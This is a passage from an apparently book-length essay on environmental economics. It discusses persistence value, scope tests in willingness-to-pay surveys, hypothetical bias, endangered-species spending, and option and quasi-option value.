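Biologists have tried to estimate how large a population must be to survive. In 1981 Mark Shaffer tentatively defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Lochran Traill and co-authors collected three decades of published estimates in 2007 and found a median of about 4,200 animals. Large populations can still die out, however. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914 after decades of hunting and forest clearance. Extra animals protect a species better from bad luck, such as a harsh winter, than from a threat that reaches every member.

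To put the argument into a formula, let V be what a person would pay to turn certain extinction into certain survival, and let P(N) be the chance that a population of N animals persists. For a programme that raises the population from N₀ to N₁:

WTP = V × [P(N₁) − P(N₀)]

Under the formula, a 50 per cent chance of survival is worth half as much as certain survival, which is reasonable when the sums are small compared with income.

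Suppose that V is $50, that P(N) = 1 − exp(−N/1000), and that every animal will die without the programme:

| Survivors | Chance of persistence | WTP |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | $20 |
| 2,000 | 86% | $43 |
| 20,000 | Almost 100% | $50 |
| 200,000 | Almost 100% | $50 |

WTP more than doubles as the number of survivors rises from 500 to 2,000, which is a scope elasticity of 0.57. It rises by only $7 between 2,000 and 200,000 survivors, an elasticity of 0.03. The same person would look sensitive or insensitive to scope depending on which numbers the researcher chose.

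The starting population also matters. If 20,000 animals would survive anyway, this person would pay almost nothing to raise the number to 200,000, because the species is already safe.

### Birds that were not the last of their kind

This argument probably doesn't explain the bird study's elasticity of 0.02 from 2,000 to 200,000 birds, because the birds in the oil ponds were not the last of their species. Desvousges and colleagues told the Georgia shoppers that the victims included mallards, pintails, white-fronted geese, snow geese and greater sandhill cranes, and that 8.5 million waterfowl used the flyway. They didn't suggest in the questionnaire that any of these species might die out.

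Saving 200,000 birds would keep the population at about 8.5 million instead of 8.3 million. Its chance of persisting is practically 1 in both cases, so the formula gives a WTP of almost zero. Even someone with a large V, who would pay $10,000 to prevent the extinction of the mallard, has no reason on this argument to pay for the netting. Persistence value predicts payments near zero in all three groups, but the shoppers offered about $80.

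Some shoppers may have thought the deaths threatened the whole population. The survey allows a partial check because it asked whether people agreed that covering the ponds would not significantly affect the number of waterfowl in the flyway. Those who agreed had little reason to pay to keep the population from dying out, yet their WTP did not differ significantly from other people's in any of the three groups.

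The survey also asked whether "any death of a migratory waterfowl is a serious problem". In the final linear equations, people who agreed were willing to pay $39 to $62 more, depending on the group, although the logarithmic equations showed no significant difference. Concern about individual deaths predicted WTP somewhat better than beliefs about the population. But people who think every death is serious have a strong reason to care whether the netting prevents 2,000 deaths or 200,000.

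### Wolves and lakes in Wisconsin

The persistence argument is more plausible for wolves in Wisconsin, because only about 200 lived in the north of the state in the late 1990s. In *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) asked property owners in two northern counties the most they would pay, in a single payment, to raise the number to 300 or to 800.

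The survey covered three other issues too, each in a smaller and a larger version. One was spear fishing by Chippewa people, whose right to fish outside their reservations the courts had upheld and which most respondents disliked. Interviewers telephoned each person twice, about two weeks apart. In the first call they picked one version of each issue at random, and in the second they asked about the other. In all, 617 people completed both interviews. The averages come from the first call, so they compare separate groups:

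| What people would pay for | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water in one chain of lakes, or in all the lakes of two counties | $107 | $260 |
| An end to spear fishing in the same chain, or in all the lakes | $47 | $102 |
| 300 wolves, or 800 | $42 | $40 |
| Biodiversity in two counties, or in all of northern Wisconsin | $173 | $125 |

Forty-two per cent of people would pay nothing for either 300 or 800 wolves in Wisconsin. They were most often Wisconsin men who had little sympathy with environmentalism and thought wolves unimportant. Of the rest, some offered more for 800 than for 300, some the same and some less. The averages are nevertheless what one might expect if everyone wanted wolves to survive in Wisconsin and thought 300 were enough.

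One person offered $500 for 300 wolves but only $100 for 800, thinking that so many wolves would provoke public hostility, which would be bad for the wolves and their supporters. Another, who feared conflict between wolves and people, offered $200 for 300 and $100 for 800. Respondents overall were much more satisfied with 300 wolves than with 800. Paying less for more wolves is rational if, beyond some number, each extra wolf does more harm than good. But these people took the number into account, and a persistence value alone would not make them prefer the smaller one.

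Similar answers about the lakes are harder to defend. Someone offered $500 to clean the local chain and $100 to clean all the lakes, explaining that they owned property on the chain and felt more responsible for it. Heberlein and colleagues regard such answers as reasonable, since people know and like some places more than others. But cleaning all the lakes would include cleaning the chain. The lower offer makes sense if this person was stating a fair contribution or feared that the money would be spread too thinly, but the question asked for the most they would pay to have all the lakes cleaned.

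Not everyone who passed the test had a better reason, either. One person offered $30 for 300 wolves and $75 for 800, admitted to knowing "very little" about them, and hoped for a better chance of seeing and hearing them, which is a use value. Another person offered $100 for either set of lakes because that was the most their family would give to any such programme.

For each of the four issues, most people did not offer more for the larger version. Even for clean water, where the average more than doubled, only 41 per cent offered more. This result is unusual for a test that asks the same people about both versions, and the two-week gap may have kept them from comparing the two. The researchers concluded that passing a scope test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a survey to produce valid values.

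In *The scope test revisited*, Banerjee and Murphy (2005) reached a similar conclusion from theory. People whose preferences are complete and continuous, and who always want more of a good, must offer more for a larger quantity. But people with consistent preferences don't always want more, like the person who preferred 300 wolves to 800. People can also offer more for a larger quantity even if their preferences are inconsistent.

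### Diminishing value

Value can also rise with quantity but by less with each addition. Rollins and Lyke (1997), in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, tested this with parks in the far north of Canada. Biologists had divided the country into 39 ecological regions, ten of which had no national park. The survey asked Canadians whether they would vote for a one-off tax to create one, two, four or all ten of the missing parks. Only 3 per cent of those who voted in favour thought they might ever visit, so use value was small.

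If U(y) is the benefit a person gets from y new parks, and λ is the benefit of an extra dollar, then, leaving aside any effect of income:

WTP(y) = U(y) / λ

If each new park adds less to U than the one before, each also adds less to WTP. The postal survey produced these averages, in Canadian dollars:

| New parks | WTP | Added by the extra parks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $114.66 | $114.66 |
| 2 | $147.17 | $32.51 |
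| 4 | $211.33 | $64.16 |
| 10 | $212.45 | $1.12 |

The scope elasticity is 0.44 between one park and four, but only 0.01 between four and ten. A researcher who compared only four parks with ten would have concluded that people ignored the number of parks. A parallel telephone survey found that the last six parks added $34 to willingness to pay, which was not significantly different from zero.

The third and fourth parks each added as much as the second, but the last six added almost nothing, so the value of extra parks did not decline smoothly. People had detailed descriptions of four parks and only a general account of the other six, but this does not seem to explain the pattern, because those who read none of the detailed descriptions offered $218 for all ten parks and those who read all four offered $216. Many people may have had an idea of what a good programme of northern parks was worth,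 and felt that four parks were enough to make up such a programme.

Rollins and Lyke suggest that diminishing value could explain the bird study too, since all three numbers of birds may have been large enough that saving more added little value. But the value of each extra bird would have to fall very fast. At $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, the first 2,000 are worth 4 cents each and the other 198,000 about 0.004 cents each. Yet all 200,000 made up only about 2 per cent of the flyway's waterfowl. It is hard to see why saving the first 0.02 per cent would satisfy almost all of a person's concern.

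Economists often assume diminishing value without testing it. Horowitz, List and McConnell (2004) remarked in *Diminishing Marginal Value* that there was surprisingly little evidence of how strong it is, or even that it exists.

Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, showed that under standard theory the response to scope can be arbitrarily small if people's well-being approaches a ceiling as they get more of one good. The persistence formula has a ceiling of this kind, at V. A weak response therefore doesn't prove that a survey has failed. They added that this doesn't make every weak response acceptable, and that researchers should consider how well ordinary purchases can substitute for the environmental good.

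Their result removes a theoretical objection to flat answers but doesn't explain any particular set of them. Since the ceiling could lie almost anywhere, an explanation needs separate evidence that people are close to it. For a species reduced to a few thousand animals, a biologist's estimate of its chance of survival could provide that evidence. There is no comparable evidence that people would be close to a ceiling after saving 2,000 ducks out of 8.5 million.

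### Substitutes

An extra animal or place can also be worth less when people already have a substitute for it. For example, a family that wants somewhere clean to swim has less need for a second clean lake once it has one.

Kahneman and colleagues replied that anyone who takes this explanation seriously should accept its consequences. If Toronto residents would pay almost as much to clean a few of Ontario's lakes as all of them because the lakes are substitutes, then cleaning a few would satisfy nearly all of the public's demand, which they wrote would be "good news for polluters".

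This doesn't refute the explanation, because people could really have such preferences, but it suggests checking whether they would be content to leave the other lakes dirty. In Wisconsin they apparently would not, since they offered $153 more for clean water in all the lakes than in one chain, although that is a modest increase for more than 2,000 extra lakes. But someone who cares only that wolves survive in the state could be content with 300. The reply is strong against people who would be dismayed to get only what their answers imply they want.

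### Animals, species and chances of survival

Surveys about "saving more" can vary the number of animals in a species, the number of species, or a species' chance of survival. Persistence value gives a reason to ignore only the number of animals. If a person values several species separately, the formula becomes a sum over them:

WTP = V₁ × ΔP₁ + V₂ × ΔP₂ + …

Here each ΔP is the rise in one species' chance of survival. With V at $50 for every species, the formula predicts:

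| What the larger programme adds | WTP, smaller programme | WTP, larger programme |
|---|---|---|
| Animals: 200,000 survivors of one species instead of 20,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Probability: a rise of 80 percentage points in one species' chance of survival instead of 10 | $5 | $40 |
| Species: ten species saved from certain extinction instead of one | $50 | $500 |

The $500 figure depends on the assumption that saving one species doesn't make a person care less about saving the next. If it does, the value of each additional species diminishes, and that claim needs its own defence. A population of 200,000 cranes may be no safer from extinction than one of 20,000, but protecting cranes does nothing to stop a frog species from dying out. The Canadian parks raise the same issue, since each would have protected a different kind of ecosystem, and stopping at four would leave six regions without a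 park.

Surveys have found weak responses in the very cases where persistence value predicts strong ones. Gunawardena and colleagues found that people would pay about the same total for three species as for five. Richardson and Loomis found no significant difference in willingness to pay between endangered species and threatened ones, which have less to gain from a rescue. When people ranked species for DeKay and McClelland, they added a species' chance of survival to its appeal, although the formula requires multiplying the two.

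### Does the species matter, or its members?

The persistence argument also depends on the claim that people value the species and not its members. Philosophers disagree about whether people should. Holmes Rolston argued in 1985 that a species is a form of life that renews itself through its members, and that extinction destroys this form as well as the individuals. He called extinction a kind of "superkilling". On this view, the death of the last thousand cranes is much worse than the death of a thousand cranes out of a million, even if each bird suffers the same amount.

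Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that a species as such has no beliefs, wants or desires, and so no interests that anyone could harm. Peter Singer likewise holds that only the interests of beings that can feel matter, and that equal suffering counts equally in a rare animal and a common one. Tom Regan argued in 1983 that individual animals have rights, and that belonging to a rare species gives an animal no extra rights. All three can still support conservation for the sake of the animals alive now, or of people and animals who will live later, but they cannot treat the number of animals as irrelevant once the species is safe.

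Lilly-Marlene Russow argued in 1981 that people who say they value a species really value its individual members, largely for aesthetic reasons, and want there to be more of them in future. Such a person might be satisfied with enough tigers to admire, so here too their interest can fade as the number rises, although each tiger has just as strong an interest in staying alive when other tigers are safe.

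A person can care about both the species and its members. If w is what they would pay for the welfare of each additional animal saved, then:

WTP = V × [P(N₁) − P(N₀)] + w × (N₁ − N₀)

For the birds in the oil ponds, the part for persistence is almost zero. The $8 difference between the largest and smallest groups implies that w is about 0.004 cents per bird. At that rate, concern for the birds' welfare accounts for 8 cents of the $80 that people offered to save 2,000 birds. Sampling error could have hidden a difference of up to about $37, but welfare would still account for only 37 cents of the $80.

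The formula assumes that w is the same for every bird. A person could instead care less about each additional bird without being inconsistent. But the last bird to drown suffers as much as the first, so the decline in concern reflects a limit in the person's sympathy.

A simple choice would distinguish people who care only whether a species persists from everyone else. Suppose two programmes cost the same, but one would save 2,000 of the flyway's waterfowl and the other 200,000. Someone who wanted only to keep the species in existence should be indifferent between them.

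## What is paid and spent, compared with what is said

The Georgia shoppers who said they would pay about $80 a year for netting over oil ponds never had to pay it. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. If the gap is wide, people would really pay even less than the modest sums they state in surveys.

### Surveys with real money

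To measure hypothetical bias, researchers ask some people what they would pay, ask others to actually pay, and divide the first average by the second. In 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio was 1.35. A few of the ratios were very high, which may be why economists often say that surveys overstate values two or three times. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) collected 115 comparisons for consumer goods and found a smaller overstatement, about a fifth.

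Researchers can narrow the gap by warning people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate (known as cheap talk), convincing them that the results will influence a real decision, or asking how sure they are and counting doubtful yeses as noes. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found that all three help. They also found less bias in choice experiments, the opposite of what Boyle had warned.

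Bias can be much larger for donations to protect nature. Kristin Seip and Jon Strand asked 101 Norwegians in the early 1990s whether they would pay 200 kroner to join a nature conservation society, and 64 said yes. When the same people later received a real invitation to join, six paid.

Patricia Champ and three co-authors ran a closer test in 1997, using a project to remove old dirt roads near the Grand Canyon and return the land to wilderness. They asked some people for a real donation and others whether they would give if asked. Many more people said they would give than gave. But stated and real donations roughly matched when the researchers counted only the stated donors who rated their certainty at ten out of ten. Some of the bias therefore seems to come from people who say yes when they are unsure.

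### Free riding

The real donations probably understated the value people place on the species, so neither experiment shows that the survey answers were wrong as measures of value. Suppose a charity needs $10 million to save the whooping crane, and a household would give up $36 to see it saved. If every dollar adds equally to the chance of success, the household's $36 raises that chance by 0.00036 percentage points. If the household cares only about the cranes, that increase is worth about a hundredth of a cent to it, so it would keep its money and hope that others give, which is called free riding.

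A household that values the cranes' survival at $36 should vote for a $36 tax to save them, because they will survive only if the tax passes and everyone pays. The same household might still give nothing when asked for a donation, so voluntary gifts understate what people would accept as a tax.

People free ride only partly. In laboratory games where players divide money between themselves and a common fund, they typically put 40 to 60 per cent into the fund at first and less as the game goes on. Warm glow and a sense of duty probably account for some of these contributions. Still, the true value is likely to be lower than hypothetical donations and higher than real ones.

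A binding vote is therefore a better check on a survey than voluntary donations are. Christian Vossler and Joe Kerkvliet surveyed residents of Corvallis, Oregon, before a vote on a tax for the city's riverfront, and Robert Johnston surveyed a Rhode Island village before a vote on its water supply. Both surveys came close to predicting the result. Americans also approve about three-quarters of the local and state ballot measures that raise money for land conservation. But people use riverfronts, drinking water and parks themselves, and there is much less evidence of how they would vote on a tax to save an animal they will never see.

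### What the United States spends

Taxes already pay for most species protection in the United States, under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. In the latest official account, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Federal and State Endangered and Threatened Species Expenditures Fiscal Year 2022* (2026), federal agencies reported spending $801.4 million and states $33.3 million, a total of $834.8 million. That is about $6.40 for each of the country's 131 million households, to cover some 1,850 domestic species.

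The money is spread very unevenly:

| Listed animal | Spending, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Steelhead trout, Middle Columbia River | $42.2 million |
| North Atlantic right whale | $29.4 million |
| Northern spotted owl | $9.1 million |
| Hawaiian monk seal | $4.4 million |
| Whooping crane, four populations together | $1.1 million |
| Tumbling Creek cavesnail | $20,000 |
| Royal marstonia, a snail | $1,000 |

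The top 20 entries received $374.8 million, just over half of the money that agencies could assign to particular species. Fourteen of those entries are populations of salmon or steelhead, which the law lists separately. The cavesnail is close to the middle of the ranking. The entries ranked below 1,000th together received about $5 million, slightly less than the agencies spent on one population of Steller sea lions.

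Even these small amounts may overstate the spending that directly helps a species. The report lists $13,500 for the Kauai ʻōʻō, a Hawaiian honeyeater last heard in 1987 and declared extinct by the government in 2023. Dozens of surviving plant species received about the same. That amount presumably pays for staff time and paperwork more often than for fieldwork.

Appeal partly explains which species get the money. In the 1990s Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman found that the government spent more on larger animals, and on mammals and birds, than their danger of extinction would justify. But the Western Livestock Journal's *Most ESA funding given to two species*, summarising an Associated Press analysis, attributes salmon's top place in spending to the hydroelectric dams that block the fish, and to the Native American tribes and commercial fishing interests that want them back. Much of the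 largest share of the budget therefore goes to animals with use value, and part of it repairs damage from dams.

The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for Implementation of the Endangered Species Act Since FY2017* (2026) reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service's main account for endangered species work has fallen since 2017 from $317.5 million to $277.5 million, after inflation. Estimated funding for the agency that protects marine species rose from $196.7 million in 2017 to $220.5 million in 2025. The Fish and Wildlife Service as a whole lost a net 1,538 employees between January 2025 and February 2026. One witness told the Senate that, for lack of money, nobody was actively working on nearly 30 per cent of the steps in species' recovery plans.

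Legal protections may also weaken. In April 2025 the government proposed that destroying a listed animal's habitat should no longer count as harm prohibited by the Endangered Species Act. H.R. 1897, which a House committee has approved, would give states more control over threatened species. Supporters of state control say local agencies know the animals better, while critics doubt states have the money.

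### The owl's value and the owl's cost

The northern spotted owl allows a direct comparison between what people say and what the country pays. Loomis and White's figure of $95 a year came from a national survey by Daniel Hagen, James Vincent and Patrick Welle, so it is fair to apply it to the whole country:

$95 × 131 million households ≈ $12.4 billion a year

Agencies spent $9.1 million on the owl in 2022, or 7 cents per household. The stated value is nearly 1,400 times as large. Halving that value to correct for hypothetical bias leaves $6.2 billion. Halving it again, on the harsh assumption that everyone who ignored the questionnaire would pay nothing, leaves $3.1 billion, still more than 300 times what agencies spent.

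But the agencies' spending is a small part of what the owl has cost. It lives in old forests that timber companies wanted to cut. After the government listed it in 1990 and courts blocked timber sales, logging on federal land in the Pacific Northwest fell by more than three-quarters. Claire Montgomery, Gardner Brown and Darius Adams estimated in 1994 that giving the owl a 91 per cent chance of survival would cost the economy about $33 billion, mostly in lost timber. At 4 per cent interest, that is equivalent to:

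$33 billion × 0.04 ≈ $1.3 billion a year, or about $10 per household

The reduced survey value is now about two and a half times the cost, instead of more than 300 times. Both figures are imprecise, because the survey asked about old forests as well as owls, and the logging limits that the government adopted differed from the plan that Montgomery and her co-authors studied. The prices also date from the early 1990s. Still, the conservation budget is a poor measure of the country's concern for the owl, because it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the cost.

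Nobody asked households to approve that $10. Mills and loggers bore a large share of the loss without choosing to. The cost shows how much American law could impose to protect an owl, which may be more or less than most Americans would have agreed to pay.

### The world budget

Global estimates are rougher. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report from the Paulson Institute and two partners, estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on biodiversity in 2019 and would need to spend $722 billion to $967 billion a year by 2030. Most of the shortfall is for changing how people farm, fish and manage land, and much less is for rescuing particular species.

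Donal McCarthy and co-authors estimated the cost of those rescues in 2012. They asked experts what it would cost to move each of 211 threatened birds down one category of extinction risk, then extrapolated to all 1,115 threatened birds. The total was $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a year for a decade, of which governments and charities were providing about 12 per cent. The estimate for all known threatened species was $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year. Protecting and managing the most important sites on land would cost about $76 billion a year.

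The species figure is uncertain, because birds are better studied than most other groups and the list of threatened species has since more than doubled. But even $4.8 billion is less than 60 cents a year per person. Governments spend far more on subsidies that harm nature, such as support for fossil fuels, overfishing and intensive farming. Doug Koplow and Ronald Steenblik put these at $2.6 trillion or more a year in 2024, which is about $4.8 billion every 16 hours.

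In 2022 almost every country agreed to 23 targets for 2030, including a cut of $500 billion a year in harmful subsidies. Rich countries also agreed to give poorer ones $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), an account of the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan that October, reports that they missed that goal. Delegates there complained of falling aid and a 27 per cent drop in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030. A fund through which companies were meant to pay for using genetic information from wild species was nearly empty after two years.

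The conference found the world off track on the 23 targets. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), countries responded with a plan, the Yerevan Pathway, that includes tackling harmful subsidies and increasing support for developing countries. Announcements there included nearly $2 billion in new funding, $500 million of it for species recovery. That $500 million would cover at most about two months of McCarthy's annual estimate for all threatened species.

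### Extinctions, declared and prevented

The International Union for Conservation of Nature keeps the Red List, the standard register of species at risk. The list now counts 50,633 threatened species, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026), a Serbian news report. Scientists have also assessed many more species, and the threatened share is 28 per cent, the same as in 2021, so the higher count does not by itself show a steep decline in nature.

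Extinctions are also declared late, because scientists wait until they are nearly certain. In October 2025 the IUCN declared the slender-billed curlew, a shorebird, extinct, three decades after the last confirmed sighting, in Morocco. Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reported that the July update of the Red List confirmed the extinction of five marsupials.

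In 2020, Friederike Bolam and co-authors estimated how many bird and mammal extinctions conservation had prevented. They chose species that had come close to extinction, compiled information on the threats and rescue efforts, and asked experts how likely each species was to have died out if nobody had acted. They concluded that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions since 1993 (21 to 32 of birds and 7 to 16 of mammals). Over the same period, 15 bird and mammal species had died out or probably had, so without conservation the number would have been about three to four times as high.

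These judgments may be generous, because they concern events that did not happen and come from experts who mostly work in conservation. Yet the rescues are often well documented. The Arabian oryx died out in the wild in the 1970s. Nitnaware (2026) reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* that more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild, after decades of captive breeding and release. The sei whale has increased from about 15,000 adults to 45,000 since the mid-1970s, mainly because whalers stopped killing it. That rescue took little public money, although it meant ending a trade.

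### A dam and an island

In 1973 a zoologist found a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in a stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the Tellico Dam was about to flood. The government listed the fish as endangered, and opponents of the dam sued. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the Endangered Species Act forbade finishing the dam, because Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress had already spent more than $100 million on the dam, and it was nearly complete.

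Congress soon showed that it had not meant the Endangered Species Act to protect species at any cost. It created a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt projects from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico Dam, partly because the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a clause of a spending bill, and the valley flooded. For about 15 months, a court order had made the United States accept a large cost to protect an obscure fish.

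The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers. They later found more elsewhere. The government took the fish off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Near and co-authors reported that it was an eastern population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species.

The Bramble Cay melomys, a brown rodent, fared much worse. It lived only on a coral island of a few hectares in the Torres Strait, north of Australia, where storms and rising seas kept washing away the plants it ate. The obvious way to save it was to catch some and breed them elsewhere. The authorities had a recovery plan by 2008 but never fully carried it out. When a team went to catch animals for a captive colony in 2014, it found none. Australia declared the species extinct in 2019.

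### Why so little is spent

Exaggeration in surveys explains only part of the gap between what people say they would pay and what the government spends. Evansen and Carter (2022), of the advocacy group Defenders of Wildlife, estimated that the Fish and Wildlife Service needed $841 million in 2024 to carry out the Act in full. Its main account received $288 million. The shortfall was about $4 per household, half of what people in Wisconsin said they would pay for the striped shiner alone. The group has an interest in a high estimate, so the true shortfall may be smaller. Households would be unwilling to cover it only if almost none of the willingness to pay they report in surveys were real.

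Free riding by individuals doesn't explain it either, since a government can make everyone pay, but governments can free ride on each other. If Brazil protects a frog, people in Norway who value the frog benefit whether or not Norway contributes, and there is no world government to tax them. The missed $20 billion goal and the quarrel in Yerevan over which countries should pay fit this explanation well. It explains less about American spending on American species.

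Opposed interests matter a great deal when saving a species means giving up something valuable. A subsidy or a dam is worth a lot to a few people, who organise to defend it, while the loss of a fish matters a little to each of millions of people. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with much at stake tend to win such contests. The exemption for Tellico is a good example, though the same mechanism can also work in an animal's favour, as it has for salmon. This explains why a majority with a weak concern loses to a minority with a strong interest, but it doesn't show that the majority's concern was strong.

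In most surveys, about four in five Americans support the Endangered Species Act. If they cared strongly about it, politicians could win votes by spending another $4 per household, but few politicians seem to think they could. Weak institutions are part of the reason, because an agency that loses a quarter of its staff cannot spend money well or remind anyone of what is missing. But the strength of institutions also depends partly on how much voters care.

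The extinction of the melomys is the hardest case to explain without assuming the concern is small. No industry wanted the island, a rescue would have been cheap, and Australia is rich. Many Australians would probably have agreed to pay a few cents each if asked, but hardly anyone knew the animal existed, and those responsible for it did not act in time. Concern this weak may be sincere and still fail to save a species, even when saving it would cost very little, because it gives people too little reason to find out which species need help.

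## Keeping a species because it may prove useful later

People can have a reason to keep a species they don't care about, because it may prove useful later. The Bramble Cay melomys, for example, might have carried a gene that medical researchers would have wanted, and its extinction has made that much harder to find out. Economists distinguish two concepts with similar names. Option value is what a person would pay, beyond the expected benefit, to keep a possible future use available. It depends on the person's attitude to risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice in order to use information that arrives later, and it can't be negative.

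### Paying to keep a choice open

Burton Weisbrod introduced option value in 1964 with the example of a private park full of giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay but still can't cover the costs, so closing the park looks efficient. Weisbrod pointed out that other people might want to visit one day and would pay something now to keep that possible. The owner has no way to collect this money, but it should count even if those people never visit. Weisbrod expected option value to matter most for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that are very costly to bring back. Banzhaf recounts that Krutilla soon applied the idea to wild places.

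Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, followed the quarrel that came next. Economists already counted people's expected consumer surplus, which is the most they would pay for something beyond its price, multiplied by the chance that they will want it. Millard Long thought Weisbrod had merely rediscovered this, and called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Cotton Lindsay thought it was something extra, like an insurance premium. The dispute came down to the sign of a difference:

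option value = option price − expected consumer surplus

The option price is the most someone would pay now for the right to use a good later, whether or not they end up using it. In 1971 Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued that this price is always higher than the expected consumer surplus for risk-averse people (those who would turn down a fair bet) who are unsure whether they will want the good. Reiling and Anderson found the proof unconvincing because it assumed, without good reason, that two different outcomes would leave a person equally well off. In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that the option price can be lower than the expected consumer surplus even for someone who is risk-averse.

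An example shows why. Suppose a hiker has an even chance of being well next year, when a trip to see wild cranes would be worth $100, or ill, when the hiker would stay at home. The expected surplus is $50. But illness would also cost the hiker a lot of income, so a dollar would then matter twice as much. The hiker has to pay the option price P in either case, and the most they would pay is the sum at which the expected gain when well equals the expected loss when ill:

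0.5 × (100 − P) = 0.5 × 2P, so P ≈ $33

The option value is $33 − $50, or about −$17. Buying the option makes this person's life riskier, because it takes money away when they need it most and can't use the park. If a dollar mattered half as much in the year at home as in the year of a visit, P would be about $67 and the option value about $17.

Richard Bishop identified a more favourable case in 1982, in which people know they will want something and doubt only that it will still exist. A risk-averse person in that position will pay extra for a guarantee. This case fits some endangered species better than it fits Weisbrod's park, although few conservation programmes can guarantee a species' survival.

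There are two reasons not to simply add a positive option value to the case for preservation. First, the electricity from a dam may have an option value too. Second, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that the cost of bearing a project's risk almost disappears when a government spreads that risk over millions of taxpayers. Schmalensee recommended using the expected surplus and accepting that it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

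### Waiting to find out

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a reason for caution that doesn't depend on disliking risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in the same year. Both analyses concern an irreversible choice made by someone who will know more later.

Suppose the owner of a habitat can gain $60 million by developing it now or $40 million by developing it next period. A plant that grows only there has a 0.4 probability of being worth $100 million and is otherwise worth nothing. The owner will know which by next period.

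If the owner will learn nothing in the meantime, preserving the plant for good has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40, and developing later is also worth 40. The owner therefore does better to develop now, which is worth 60.

If the owner will learn what the plant is worth before the second decision, they can preserve the habitat when the news is good and develop it when the news is bad:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64

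Since 64 is more than 60, the owner should wait. Keeping the habitat is worth 64 with learning and 40 without, so the quasi-option value is 24.

Michael Hanemann restated the idea in a form that makes the source of the gain easy to see. If K is the value of keeping the habitat next period and D is the value of developing it then:

quasi-option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

E means the expected value. The first term is what the owner gets by choosing after the news arrives, and the second is what they get by choosing beforehand. Choosing with more information can't be worse on average, so the difference is never negative.

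The prospect of learning is worth only 4 to the owner, even though the quasi-option value is 24, because without that prospect they would develop now and get 60. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) describes quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, because it measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided not to develop yet. If developing now paid 70, the quasi-option value would still be 24, but the owner should develop now anyway, so the information would be worth nothing to them.

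Freeman missed this distinction when he argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which is 4 in the first case here and −6 in the second. They agreed with him that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit of keeping a species. It corrects for planning that ignores future learning. An analyst who correctly values waiting at 64 and then adds 24 counts the learning twice.

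The result also depends on how likely research is to settle the question before the second decision. If that probability is q, waiting is worth 40 + 24q. This exceeds 60 only if q is above five-sixths, so the mere possibility that someone will eventually study the plant does not justify waiting.

Freeman's better objection was that people sometimes learn only by developing. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, which strengthens the case for at least some drilling. Fisher and Hanemann accept this but think it seldom applies to wild species, since biologists learn what a plant is good for by studying it, not by clearing the land. Preservation can also be hard to reverse. The OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that policy costs, like losses, can be irreversible, for instance when a government buys equipment that has only one use.

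In the 1970s, a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a wild perennial relative of corn that resists several major viruses. Fisher and Hanemann estimated what keeping that land undeveloped would have been worth before anyone knew about the plant. They assumed a one-in-four chance of any benefit, and a benefit of at most $6.8 billion from cheaper corn. Expected future gains from developing the land were about four times those from preserving it, yet the quasi-option value was $328 million. Their method is more useful than the number, because they assumed both the odds and the value of development. Officials who want to allow for later learning but lack such figures need another way to decide.

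### A safe minimum standard

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at Berkeley, proposed a safe minimum standard in 1952. He wanted governments to keep renewable resources out of the "critical zone", where decline becomes impossible or uneconomic to reverse. For a species, the standard means keeping a large enough population, and enough habitat, for it to survive. He thought of the cost as a kind of insurance premium, usually small next to the loss it might prevent.

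Bishop developed the idea for endangered species in 1978. His rule was to keep the species unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably high. This means the project's supporters must show that the cost of preservation is too great, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires defenders of the species to show that it is worth more than the project. The difference matters a good deal when nobody knows what the species is worth.

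He supported the rule with a simple game. Suppose keeping a plant costs $10 million, and a disease may break out that only this plant could cure, preventing $100 million of harm. The most society can lose is $10 million if it keeps the plant and $100 million if it lets the plant die out. Someone who wants to make the worst outcome as mild as possible will keep it.

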